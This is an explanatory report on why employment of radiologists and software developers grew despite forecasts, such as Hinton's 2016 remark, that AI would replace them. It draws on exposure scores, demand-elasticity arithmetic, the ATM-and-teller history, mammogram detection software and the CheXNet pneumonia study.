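# Why radiologist and programmer jobs did not collapse after predictions that AI would replace them

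## Tasks, occupations and how employment is counted

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, and programmers create software. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that artificial intelligence would soon do radiologists' work and said people should stop training them. After ChatGPT gave a mass audience access to code-writing AI in 2022, technologists and executives began to make similar forecasts about programmers. AI did get much better at reading images and writing code, but by late 2026 the United States had more radiologists than in 2016, at higher pay, and more software developers than in 2022. However, employment had fallen among young developers and in the small official category "computer programmer".

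Most explanations of that gap start from the difference between a task and an occupation. A task is one activity within a job, such as reading a scan or writing a function (a short, self-contained piece of a program). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2010 SOC User Guide* defines a job as the specific set of tasks that one worker performs, and an occupation as a category of jobs with similar work and skills. In the guide's example, statisticians count a turnpike toll collector under the occupation "cashiers".

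In a 2026 book discussed in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that one person does together because splitting them up would be less efficient. If one doctor spotted a shadow on a lung and another judged how urgent it was, the second would have to go through the scan and the patient's history again.

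### Two working days

Radiologists do more than read images. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz (2025) averaged two observational studies and estimated that radiologists spend 66.7 percent of their working time performing and interpreting imaging studies. They spend another 5.5 percent on protocoling (choosing how the machine should take the images), about 12 percent talking to technologists, nurses and other doctors, and 0.2 percent with patients. The rest is personal time and miscellaneous tasks.

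These numbers come from two small studies. One centred on a single trainee in neuroradiology. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* describes the other, in which an observer followed 14 radiologists at three Vancouver-area hospitals in autumn 2012. Health Imaging reported that radiologists in that study spent only 36.4 percent of their day interpreting images. This differs from Langlotz's figure partly because his category also includes procedures that radiologists perform by hand.

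No comparable time log is available here for a software developer, but the official task list on O*NET OnLine, the US Labor Department's description of occupations, suggests what a day might include. A developer might spend the morning tracing a fault in a payment page, an hour after lunch working out with a customer what a new feature should do and whether the budget allows it, and the rest of the afternoon writing and testing the feature. Little of the official list is about coding. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, think this is misleading, because developers' own accounts of their duties suggest that they write a great deal of code.

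### Exposure

Exposure measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or speed up. The version most later research uses comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Human annotators and GPT-4 rated the 19,265 tasks on the Labor Department's list by whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality. A task usually scores 1 if the language model passes this test alone, 0.5 if it would pass only with extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is an average over its tasks. According to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), scores range from 0.069 for construction and extraction work to 0.741 for computer and mathematical work.

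A score of 0.741 does not mean that 74 percent of the jobs will disappear. Eloundou and colleagues said that their measure does not separate tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it displaces one, and that it does not predict how fast people will adopt AI. Adoption has lagged far behind what AI could do. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) found little or no use of Anthropic's model Claude on 79.4 percent of the 7,159 tasks where AI could save at least a quarter of the time.

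The scores also go out of date. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, note that policy studies still rely on ratings made for the models of early 2023. Updating the ratings is difficult, and Lund and colleagues report that when another team applied the same rubric using three newer models as raters, average exposure differed 3.6-fold. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) keeps the half-the-time test but applies it to the AI agents of 2026. Crane and Soto compared the 2023 scores with records of what people use Claude for, and the two measures agreed only about half the time on which workers belong in the most exposed fifth. Both measures, however, put more than 98 percent of coders in that fifth.

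### The arithmetic

Employment in any occupation follows from an identity:

workers = output ÷ productivity

Productivity here is output per worker, for example scans read per radiologist per year. If output grows 40 percent while productivity grows 30 percent, employment rises about 8 percent (1.4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.08). If output grows only 20 percent, employment falls about 8 percent. Forecasting job losses therefore requires forecasting output as well as what the machine can do, and people who forecast what the machine can do often leave out output.

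Getting from a faster task to a more productive worker takes one more formula. Suppose a task fills a share s of working time and AI makes it k times faster. The time needed for one unit of output, which used to be 1, becomes

(1 − s) + s/k

With Langlotz's share for performing and interpreting studies, s = 0.667, an AI that doubles the speed of that work cuts time per study to 0.67 of its original length and raises productivity by half. With the Vancouver share, 0.364, the same doubling cuts time only to 0.82 and raises productivity by 22 percent. Even if reading took no time at all, productivity could rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its original level, which is threefold in the first case and 1.57-fold in the second. The formula also favors AI, because it assumes the other tasks take no longer than before, although somebody usually has to check the AI's work.

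Langlotz did a more detailed version of this calculation, estimating the separate effects of fifteen kinds of AI tool on each task and using personal estimates where no published measurement existed. The result was 33 percent fewer radiologist hours within five years, with a range from 14 to 49 percent. Imaging volume would have to grow by 49 percent to offset a 33 percent saving. Langlotz expects growth to more than cover it, citing a near doubling of cross-sectional studies (mainly CT and MRI) over the past decade. At a steady pace, that is about 41 percent in five years, which would offset a saving of 29 percent but not quite 33. Langlotz's conclusion therefore depends mainly on treating the projected saving as the high end, on the expectation that hospitals will adopt the tools in stages and some will never adopt all of them.

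Output also responds to productivity, because cheaper things sell in larger quantities. Economists summarise the response in a number called the elasticity of demand, e. When e is constant, output varies with price raised to the power −e. Now let productivity rise by a factor A and let the price fall in step, to 1/A of its old level. Output grows by the factor A^e. Divide by productivity, as the identity requires, and employment changes by the factor

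A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

In this model, the same technology can raise or lower employment, depending on e. Suppose A is 1.3, so that each worker produces 30 percent more and the price drops by 23 percent. If e is 1.5, customers buy 48 percent more and employment rises about 14 percent. If e is 0.5, they buy only 14 percent more and employment falls about 12 percent. Cheaper output increases employment only when e is above 1, meaning that demand is elastic. When e is exactly 1, the increase in sales matches the increase in output per worker, so employment doesn't change.

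Employment does worse when labour is only part of the cost. If wages make up a share c of the cost of a unit, and other costs per unit stay the same, the price falls only to (1 − c) + c/A of its original level. With c at one half and A at 1.3, that is 0.885, a drop of about 12 percent, compared with 23 percent in the simpler model. Demand with an elasticity of 1.5 then grows by 20 percent, which is less than the growth in productivity, so employment falls by 7.5 percent. The elasticity would have to be about 2.1 to hold employment steady. If a firm keeps part of the saving as profit, the price falls even less, and where an insurer or a government programme sets the fee, the price may not change at all. Demand can also grow for reasons other than price, such as an ageing population that needs more scans.

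Nobody knew in advance which value of e applied to software. Crane and Soto say this too, and add that elastic demand seems more likely in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to develop products that use cheaper code.

### Where the numbers come from

The Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly US household survey, asks people what work they do, so it includes the self-employed. Its results come out quickly, but the sample for a single occupation is small and the figures are noisy. Radiologists are especially hard to identify because people tend to describe their jobs informally. According to the Bureau's user guide, a respondent may say "doctor" and leave out the specialty. Programmers are easier to identify, since the code list on Unionstats, a site that publishes union membership figures, has separate entries for computer programmers and software developers.

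The survey has also had other problems in recent years. Between March 2023 and March 2024 it showed total employment growing by 0.3 percent, against 1.2 percent in the government's separate monthly survey of employers' payrolls. Crane and Soto therefore take only the coders' share of employment from the CPS and multiply it by total employment from the payroll survey. The CPS has no data for October 2025, when the federal government was shut down, so they interpolated that month.

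The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey goes to employers, who generally know what their staff do. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, its sample covers about 1.1 million workplaces, surveyed in six rounds over three years. The large sample makes the survey good for measuring small occupations, but the three-year collection period makes it poor at detecting sudden changes. The May 2025 estimates, for example, still use answers from November 2022. The survey excludes the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms, so it does not count a radiologist who co-owns an unincorporated practice. The Bureau also cautions that the published estimates are not designed for comparisons over time.

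Payroll records come from companies that process wages for other employers. Researchers can use them to follow the same firms from month to month and sort workers by age, which neither government survey does well for a single occupation. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used proprietary firm-level payroll data to compare younger and older workers in occupations exposed to AI. The records cover only the payroll company's clients, who may not resemble other employers, and outsiders can rarely check the results.

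Job postings measure hiring plans, and Liu and Webber (2026) use them in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* to study how firms respond to AI. Postings change quickly when hiring plans do, but one advertisement can represent ten vacancies or none, and a firm with low staff turnover can cut its advertising sharply without shrinking. Crane and Soto note that US software postings on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, while coder employment kept growing.

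### Computer programmers and software developers

This report uses "programmer" in its everyday sense, for anyone paid mainly to create software. Official statistics divide these people into computer programmers and software developers. According to O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers*, a computer programmer creates, modifies and tests code, working from other people's specifications. A software developer analyses what users need and designs the software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* says developers give their designs to computer programmers, though some developers write the code themselves. The 2022 household survey counted nearly five times as many software developers as computer programmers.

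The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification Frequently Asked Questions* tells statisticians to classify jobs by duties rather than titles. "Java Developer", for example, is among the sample titles for computer programmers. When a job fits two occupations, statisticians are told to choose the one that requires the higher skill, so someone who designs a system and also writes all its code will tend to count as a developer. The number of computer programmers can therefore fall without any dismissals if employers give the same people more design work. A fall in that category is weak evidence about programmers as a whole, and a rise among developers may include some of the same people, reclassified.

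### Fell, slowed, or lower than otherwise

Arguments about AI and jobs often fail to distinguish three claims: that employment fell, that it grew more slowly, and that it is lower than it would have been without AI. If an occupation with 100,000 workers had been growing 5 percent a year and now grows 1 percent, it will have about 103,000 workers after three years. Employment will have grown, but more slowly than before. On the old trend the occupation would have had about 115,800 workers, some 12,700 more. Whether AI explains that shortfall depends on whether the old trend would have continued without AI.

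The first two claims need only a reliable count, but the third also needs an estimate of what employment would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto calculate how many coders there would be if coders had kept a constant share of each industry's workforce while the industries grew and shrank as they actually did. They estimate that coder employment has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but more slowly than before, and is now below that hypothetical level. The method accounts for shocks to a whole industry, such as a slump in online advertising, but not for shocks unrelated to AI that affected coders in particular. Crane and Soto name one possible example, a change in US tax law that made software development more expensive from 2022.

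Timing also makes AI's effect on employment hard to measure. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* dates the start of the decline to before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison can attribute to AI a decline that was already under way. Firms may also stop hiring because they expect AI to save labour later, in which case employment slows before productivity rises.

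## Before 2016: earlier automation in banks, offices and X-ray departments

By 2016, economists had been studying the effect of computers on jobs for more than a decade, and American radiologists had used image-reading software for almost two decades. Evidence from both was available to anyone predicting the end of an occupation.

### Routine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) examined which activities computers can take over, whereas earlier work had mostly examined which workers gain from computers. They called a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line is routine, but driving through city traffic or reading a scrawled cheque is not, because nobody knew how to write down the rules, even though most adults find these tasks easy. They explained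 this with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that "we can know more than we can tell".

They also split tasks into manual work and work with information or people, which gave four groups, and made a prediction for each.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Information and people** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's: computers replace workers | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing: computers make workers more productive |
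| **Manual** | Sorting, repetitive assembly: machines replace workers | Cleaning, truck driving: little effect either way |

In 2003, it looked as if computers would help people make diagnoses but take over tellers' work at the counter.

The mathematics behind the table is short. Output Q depends on routine labour L_R, computer capital C and nonroutine labour L_N:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1 − β) × L_N^β

with β between 0 and 1. Computers and routine workers simply add together, so firms can swap one for the other, and nobody can charge more for a routine task than a computer would cost. As computers get cheaper, pay for routine tasks falls with them. Firms then use much more routine input, and because nonroutine labour multiplies that input, each hour of nonroutine work becomes more valuable. If β is one half, halving the price of computers quadruples the routine input behind each unit of nonroutine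 labour and doubles the pay for nonroutine work. Workers who can do both kinds of task move towards the nonroutine kind.

The model holds the price of output fixed, so it can explain why the mix of tasks changes but cannot predict whether an occupation will grow.

To test it, Autor and colleagues combined task ratings from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the government handbook that preceded O*NET, with census and household survey data for 1960 to 1998. They measured each kind of task as a percentile of its 1960 distribution, which makes the 1960 average 50. Routine cognitive work rose to about 53 by 1970, then fell to 44.4 by 1998. Over the whole period, nonroutine analytic work rose to 58.7 and nonroutine work with other people to 62.2. The shift was largest in the industries that computerised fastest, but those industries hardly differed from the rest in the 1960s, before computers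 spread.

They also compared the 1977 and 1991 editions of the handbook to see how work had changed within occupations that kept the same name. These changes, which a count of job titles would miss, accounted for almost half of the effect they attributed to computers on the demand for college-educated workers.

The scheme's weakness is its assumption that computers need explicit rules. Neural networks learn from labelled examples, so a programmer does not have to know how a person recognises a tumour. Autor and colleagues mentioned such software in a footnote and said it had played little part in computerisation up to then. Once it worked well, their reason for classing medical diagnosis as safe from automation would no longer hold.

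### 47 percent or 9 percent

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne argued that machine learning had enabled computers to do much more than routine tasks, and that legal writing and truck driving would soon be automated. They expected three kinds of work to stay difficult for machines over the next decade or two: handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative work, and work that needs social intelligence, such as negotiating or caring for people.

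Frey and Osborne started with 702 occupations in O*NET. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked the 70 they felt surest about and labelled each by hand, with a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks and a 0 if not. They chose nine O*NET ratings, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, to represent the three difficult kinds of work. An algorithm learned how the ratings related to the 70 labels and then calculated a probability of computerisation for every occupation. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 0.7 as high risk, and these employed 47 percent of American workers in 2010.

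The algorithm reproduced the hand labels well. Trained on half of them and tested on the other half, it scored 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This is evidence that the group labelled occupations consistently, but it is not evidence that they judged the technology correctly, since nobody had yet automated those occupations. In some cases the algorithm's results differed from the labels. The researchers had marked waiters as not automatable, but the algorithm gave the occupation a final probability of 0.94.

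The list gave bank tellers 0.98 and computer programmers 0.48. Developers of systems software got 0.13 and developers of applications got 0.042. Physicians and surgeons got 0.0042, the fifteenth lowest of the 702 scores. Radiologists had no separate score because the classification grouped them with all other doctors. So the best-known ranking of the period placed radiology among the jobs safest from automation in the country, and software development also ranked as fairly safe.

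Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, applied the same 70 percent threshold to the United States and got 9 percent. They had no quarrel with Frey and Osborne's probabilities as a starting point. What they changed was the thing being rated, from an occupation to an individual worker's job, in four steps:

1. They took PIAAC, an international survey in which adults report what they do at work, and attached Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the American respondents by occupation. The survey records only broad occupational groups, so each respondent received several candidate probabilities.
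2. They estimated how those probabilities varied with the tasks that each respondent reported, and with education, income, firm size and other characteristics.
3. From these estimates they predicted one probability for each respondent. They gave more weight to the candidates closest to the prediction, re-estimated, and repeated this until the weights stopped changing.
4. They counted the respondents whose predicted probability was at least 70 percent.

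A made-up occupation shows why the count drops. Suppose it has 100 workers and an automation probability of 0.8. Frey and Osborne's method puts all 100 at high risk because 0.8 is above the 0.7 threshold. But if half of them process forms alone and have a probability of 0.95, while the other half also meet clients and have 0.65, the average is still 0.8 and only 50 workers are above the threshold. The count can also rise, since an occupation rated 0.6 may include some workers above 0.7. But Frey and Osborne's probabilities were bunched near 0 and 1, so rating workers individually mostly moved them from the extremes towards the middle.

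People with the same job title can do different work. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 0.98 probability of automation, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 24 percent of them do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne rated 0.92, the figure is 4 percent.

The 9 percent estimate also has problems. Predictions from this type of statistical model usually vary less than the data behind them, so some workers would have dropped below 70 percent even if their tasks had explained very little. Arntz and colleagues also trained their model on Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so if Frey and Osborne misjudged what machines could do, that mistake affects the 9 percent estimate too. A later OECD working paper by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, reported by GeekWire, estimated that about 14 percent of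 jobs in 32 countries were at high risk.

Neither estimate is a forecast of job losses, which matters more than the gap between them. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, and they left out wages, the cost of equipment, regulation and the possibility that workers would fill the time saved with other tasks. Arntz and colleagues cautioned against reading even 9 percent as a forecast because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates jobs by raising demand. Neither method measures output, so neither captures this last effect, which economists most often illustrate with bank tellers.

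### Cash machines and bank tellers

Automated teller machines spread through American banks in the 1980s and took over the tellers' task of counting out cash. In *Toil and Technology*, the economist James Bessen (2015) argued that new technology was moving workers into new jobs more than it was replacing them. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000 and the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife (2015), which reproduced Bessen's figures.

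Bessen's explanation has two parts, which also appear in Conversable Economist (2015). The first is that a branch with cash machines needed fewer staff and so cost less to run, which led banks to open more branches. According to MX, a company that sells software to banks, the average urban branch went from 21 tellers to 13. With that drop, banks would have needed 62 percent more urban branches to keep the same number of tellers in them.

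Tellers' work also changed. With machines handing out much of the cash, a teller who knew the customers could sell them profitable financial products, and Bessen wrote that dealing with people became more important to the job and handling cash less important. Autor and colleagues had predicted this kind of shift in tasks within occupations that computers enter. They had also warned that a machine can replace much of a person's work without doing everything the person does. Cash machines, they pointed out, had taken over many of a teller's functions but could not check a signature or make polite conversation.

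The evidence does not support the common claim that cash machines created teller jobs. The number of tellers grew from 500,000 to 527,000 over 17 years, or about 0.3 percent a year. The American workforce grew much faster, so tellers became a smaller share of it. The Richmond Fed (2025) describes nearly half a century of growth in branches up to about 2010, so the expansion began well before the 1980s and was not started by cheaper branches. Cash machines may have prolonged the growth, but two rising trends are not enough to show by how much.

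Teller employment has fallen sharply since about 2010. The number of bank branches had peaked at more than 90,000 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000. On its *Tellers* page, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects 294,500 in 2035, a further fall of 13 percent. The 2010 figure is less certain. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* estimates a decline of nearly 30 percent since 2010, which implies about 485,000 tellers that year. CCIA, a technology trade association, puts the 2010 figure at nearly 600,000, which implies a fall of more than 40 percent. On either count, the occupation lost far more jobs after 2010 than it had gained between 1985 and 2002.

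The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline mainly to online banking, including depositing cheques by phone, which gives customers fewer reasons to visit a branch. It also expects the remaining branches to need fewer tellers because of more capable cash machines and video kiosks that let one teller serve customers in several places.

The period up to 2010 is good evidence that a machine can take over an occupation's central task without reducing employment, as long as the cheaper service attracts enough extra business. In terms of the elasticity formula, demand for branches grew about as fast as each teller's productivity. Fortune (2026) notes that a mid-career teller in the 1980s had much less to fear from the cash machine than many forecasts suggested, since the thirty years of stable employment were long enough to cover the rest of that person's career.

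Teller jobs stayed stable because cash machines made branches cheaper to run and customers still wanted branches. Since 2010, banking by phone has reduced the number of visits, and the tellers' remaining tasks have given them little protection because most of those tasks served people who came into the branch. Frey and Osborne's 0.98 for tellers looks much more accurate now than it would have in 2002, although tellers lost work to phone banking rather than to the cash machines that people had worried about in the 1980s.

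The tellers' history therefore suggests that jobs for radiologists and programmers depend on customers as well as tasks. It matters whether people want more of the service when it gets cheaper or faster, and whether they can get it without the worker. Radiology had already produced some evidence on both points.

### Software for reading mammograms

Computer-aided detection software is an assistive tool that marks possible signs of cancer on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for the radiologist, who still reads the image and decides what to do. Mousa describes its history in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. In trials during the 1990s, radiologists who used the software read mammograms more accurately than those who did not. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. In 2001 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, began to pay for its use, and radiologists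 received an extra $7 for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 clinicians were using the software on about 74 percent of American mammograms.

The best evidence on what the software achieved came from a study of about 430,000 screening mammograms, taken between 1998 and 2002 from some 200,000 women at 43 community clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington. After seven of the clinics adopted the software, their radiologists had more suspicious marks to assess and doctors carried out 20 percent more biopsies, but they found no more cancers than before. The clinics chose whether to adopt the software, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. But it covered many women in everyday conditions, and Mousa reports that several other large studies had similar results.

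Other researchers compared the software with a second doctor. When two people read each mammogram, they found more cancers than one reader did and called slightly fewer women back for further tests. Having one reader use the software did not raise the number of cancers found, and it increased callbacks by about 10 percent. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

One likely reason that a tool that worked in trials did so poorly in clinics is that doctors relied on it too much. In a 2004 experiment, 20 breast-screening specialists read a set of films with the software's prompts, and a different group read the same films without them. The specialists with prompts identified barely half of the cancers, while the others identified 68 percent. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed, which suggests that many readers assumed an unmarked film showed no cancer.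 A separate study of 27 mammographers casts doubt on laboratory tests more generally. It found essentially no relationship between how accurately they read test films and how accurately they read real patients' films.

None of this reduced the need for radiologists. They still had to examine every image and now had to consider the software's marks as well, so there was little reason to expect them to read more mammograms per hour. The extra biopsies also made more work for other doctors. Wide adoption did not mean that the tool was useful, because Medicare paid for its use whatever the result. A forecaster in 2016 who knew only that software was helping to read three-quarters of the country's mammograms could easily have concluded that automation was well advanced.

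### From film to digital images

In the early 2000s, hospitals stopped printing scans on film and began storing them on computers, which did save radiologists' time. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital, where radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year of the change. The 98 percent gain means that each CT study took about half as much of a radiologist's time as before. That is a larger saving, though for only one kind of scan, than the 33 percent of total working hours that Langlotz expects AI to save over five years.

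Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs as a result. Between 2000 and 2008, the use of all kinds of imaging per 1,000 insured American patients rose by 60 percent. Doctors ordered more scans at each visit, while patients did not visit correspondingly more often.

Mousa's explanation is that doctors and patients no longer had to wait as long for scan results. After digitisation, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 to 38 hours for patients sent home from the emergency department, and from 84 to 35 hours for those admitted to hospital. Doctors may be able to use a faster report for urgent decisions that cannot wait three days. Similarly, doctors reserved whole-body CT for exceptional trauma cases until the early 2000s, but it became a common choice once results came back quickly. Demand could therefore respond to shorter waits even where an insurer or a government programme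 fixed the fee.

Dividing output by productivity, as in the employment identity, gives a rough idea of how well this precedent holds up. If imaging grows by 60 percent and productivity by 27 percent, hospitals need about 26 percent more radiologists. If productivity grows by 98 percent, they need about 19 percent fewer. The result depends on the mix of plain X-rays and CT, and these figures cannot settle the question, because the productivity gains come from one Canadian hospital in a single year and the growth in imaging from insured Americans over eight years. Still, the figures show that demand for imaging has, at least once, grown on the same scale as a large jump in reading speed.

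It is less clear how much of that growth digitisation caused. Scanners also got faster in those years, which gave doctors other reasons to order more scans, and the 60 percent reflects the combined effect. A hospital can also avoid layoffs and still hire fewer people than it otherwise would have.

Earlier mammogram software often needed someone to scan the film first. Storing images as computer files removed that step and also gave hospitals large archives of images with doctors' reports attached. In the 2010s, researchers began to train neural networks on archives like these.

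## 2016 and 2017: the forecast that radiologists would be replaced

On 27 October 2016, about 600 technology executives, researchers, investors and officials met at the University of Toronto's business school for a one-day conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who then divided his time between the university and Google, was there to receive an award with two other machine learning pioneers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton. According to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016), the audience gave the three a standing ovation.

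On stage, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. Chicago Booth Review quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning (machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers) would do better than radiologists, because it would "be able to get a lot more experience". He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

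The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected to Hinton's argument and that he found it compelling at the time. Gans now separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over diagnosis from images, from Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on many things outside it.

The advice was also riskier than the prediction. A radiology residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, often lasts five or six years, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If American hospitals had taken no new trainees after 2016 but had let the existing ones finish, the last of them would have qualified in about 2021. If 3 percent of radiologists then retired each year, the workforce would have been 14 percent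 smaller by 2026, the end of Hinton's longer timescale, than in 2021. If AI was not ready by then, hospitals would have needed another five or six years to train replacements.

### Learning from labelled examples

Hinton's confidence came mostly from results outside medicine. In *Dr. Geoffrey Hinton Talk* (2017), recorded in Toronto five months after the conference, he said that the old way to get a computer to do something was to work out how you would do it yourself and then explain it in "excruciating detail". With a neural network, you instead supply examples of inputs and the outputs they should produce. Autor and colleagues had assumed in 2003 that computers needed explicit rules, and this method removes that need.

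A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes on a signal if the total is large enough. The bottom layer receives an image's pixels, and the units in the top layer stand for answers such as "cat" or "dog".

An untrained network may answer "dog" to a picture of a cat. Backpropagation compares the network's answer with the correct one, then works backwards through the layers to calculate, for all the weights at once, whether to increase or decrease each one. The network could instead be trained by changing one weight slightly, keeping the change if the answer improved, and repeating this for a million weights and millions of pictures, but Hinton estimated that this would take tens of thousands of years.

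In 2012, two of Hinton's students entered such a network in a public image-recognition contest. Competing groups got about 25 percent of the images wrong, and the students' network almost halved that error rate. By 2017, networks got only about 5 percent wrong. Hinton also described a Google network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina about as well as most doctors.

Radiology was a natural next step, since hospitals had large digital archives. But the radiologist John Mongan told Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy*, an excerpt from a 2026 book on AI in health care, that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". He said they had written programs that could tell a dog from a sailboat and assumed that radiology was the same thing with medical pictures.

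### CheXNet

A year after Hinton's remark, a Stanford team announced a result that seemed to support it. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) described a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists".

The team started with a 121-layer neural network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then trained it on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 front-view chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A program had labeled each image with up to 14 conditions, based on radiologists' written reports. The team used 98,637 images for training and kept 420 to compare the network with radiologists.

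Four Stanford radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years of experience, labelled the 420 images without any information about the patients. The team had no independent record of who really had pneumonia, so they treated each reader's answers in turn as the truth. They scored CheXNet against the four radiologists, and each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of flagged images that are truly positive) with recall (the share of positive images that the reader flags):

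F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When one reader's labels serve as the ground truth for scoring another's, F1 measures how much the two readers agree. If each reader flags 100 X-rays and they have 40 in common, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.4.

CheXNet scored 0.435, while the four radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, an average of 0.387. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between CheXNet and the radiologists' average ran from 0.005 to 0.084, barely excluding zero, and the best radiologist scored higher than CheXNet. The radiologists' average also includes their agreement with CheXNet, and their agreement with one another alone is about 0.37.

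CheXNet's labels agreed with the radiologists' labels slightly more than the radiologists' labels agreed with one another. That was impressive for a program, but agreement was so low that the test could not show who was right about any patient.

The radiologists also worked under unusual conditions. Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that neither the radiologists nor the network had the patient's history or a side-view X-ray, which up to 15 percent of accurate diagnoses require. A patient's history can change the diagnosis. Wachter remembers that in the early years of AIDS, his chest radiologist would call a faintly smudged X-ray normal in one patient and a sign of a deadly lung infection in another, depending on their risk of AIDS.

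### What was wrong with the labels

The strongest criticism of CheXNet concerned its training data, ChestX-ray14. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked 50 images for each label by eye. He agreed with 60 percent of the pneumonia labels when he gave them the benefit of the doubt, and with 50 percent when he applied a standard closer to clinical practice.

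Of the images labelled "emphysema", a lung disease, 86 percent showed a different condition called subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. Among the images correctly labelled as a collapsed lung, 80 percent showed a chest drain, so a doctor had already found and treated the problem. A network could score well on those images by learning to recognise the drain.

Oakden-Rayner traced many of the errors to the reports themselves. Radiologists write for a colleague who already knows the patient, so they leave things out and may write only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray. Software can also misread a complete report. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts checked 120 images from another public collection, CheXpert. One disagreed with the labels on 61 images and the other on 60. At least one expert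 disputed the label on 70 images, and the original report supported the expert on 64 of these.

These faults weaken some of CheXNet's results more than others. Rajpurkar and colleagues also reported the best published scores on all 14 conditions, but measured them against the same unreliable labels. The pneumonia comparison is more reliable because radiologists labelled the test images. A network that could match four radiologists after learning from such poor labels would probably improve with better ones, which supports Hinton's view of where the technology was going.

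The publicity claimed more than the paper did. Stanford's announcement, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (Kubota, 2017), described the task as diagnosis, and so did a tweet by Andrew Ng, the paper's senior author. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from several kinds of information, not just X-rays. According to Practical Patient Care, Oakden-Rayner thought the paper was carefully worded and claimed only that the network detected pneumonia on X-rays.

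### The argument in four steps

Hinton stated the beginning and the end of his argument and left out the middle. In full, it runs:

1. AI will soon read medical images better than people do. CheXNet was early evidence for one disease on one kind of image. The next section covers the trials and hospital experience that followed.
2. Reading images is the job. The two time studies described earlier put reading, with or without hands-on procedures, at between a third and two-thirds of a radiologist's day. The later section on economic models of jobs as bundles considers what happens when AI takes over only part of the work.
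3. Hospitals will switch to AI and stop paying people to read images. This depends on regulators, insurers and liability as well as accuracy, and the next section covers these too.
4. Hospitals will therefore need fewer radiologists. This follows only if the number of scans grows more slowly than the number each radiologist can read, which is a matter for the section on the radiologist labour market.

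The conclusion could be true even if steps 2 and 3 are wrong. If radiologists keep their other tasks and sign every report, but AI speeds up the reading of scans and doctors order no more scans than before, hospitals need fewer radiologists. Hinton's remark did not mention demand for scans.

### Who agreed and who did not

A month before Hinton's 2016 forecast, Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016) argued in *Predicting the Future*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that machine learning would transform medicine. AuntMinnie's *Will machine learning turn radiologists into losers?* (2016) quoted their prediction that it would "displace much of the work of radiologists". They reasoned that radiologists and anatomical pathologists mostly interpret digitised images, which hospitals can feed straight to an algorithm, according to Health Imaging's *3 ways machine learning will disrupt radiology*.

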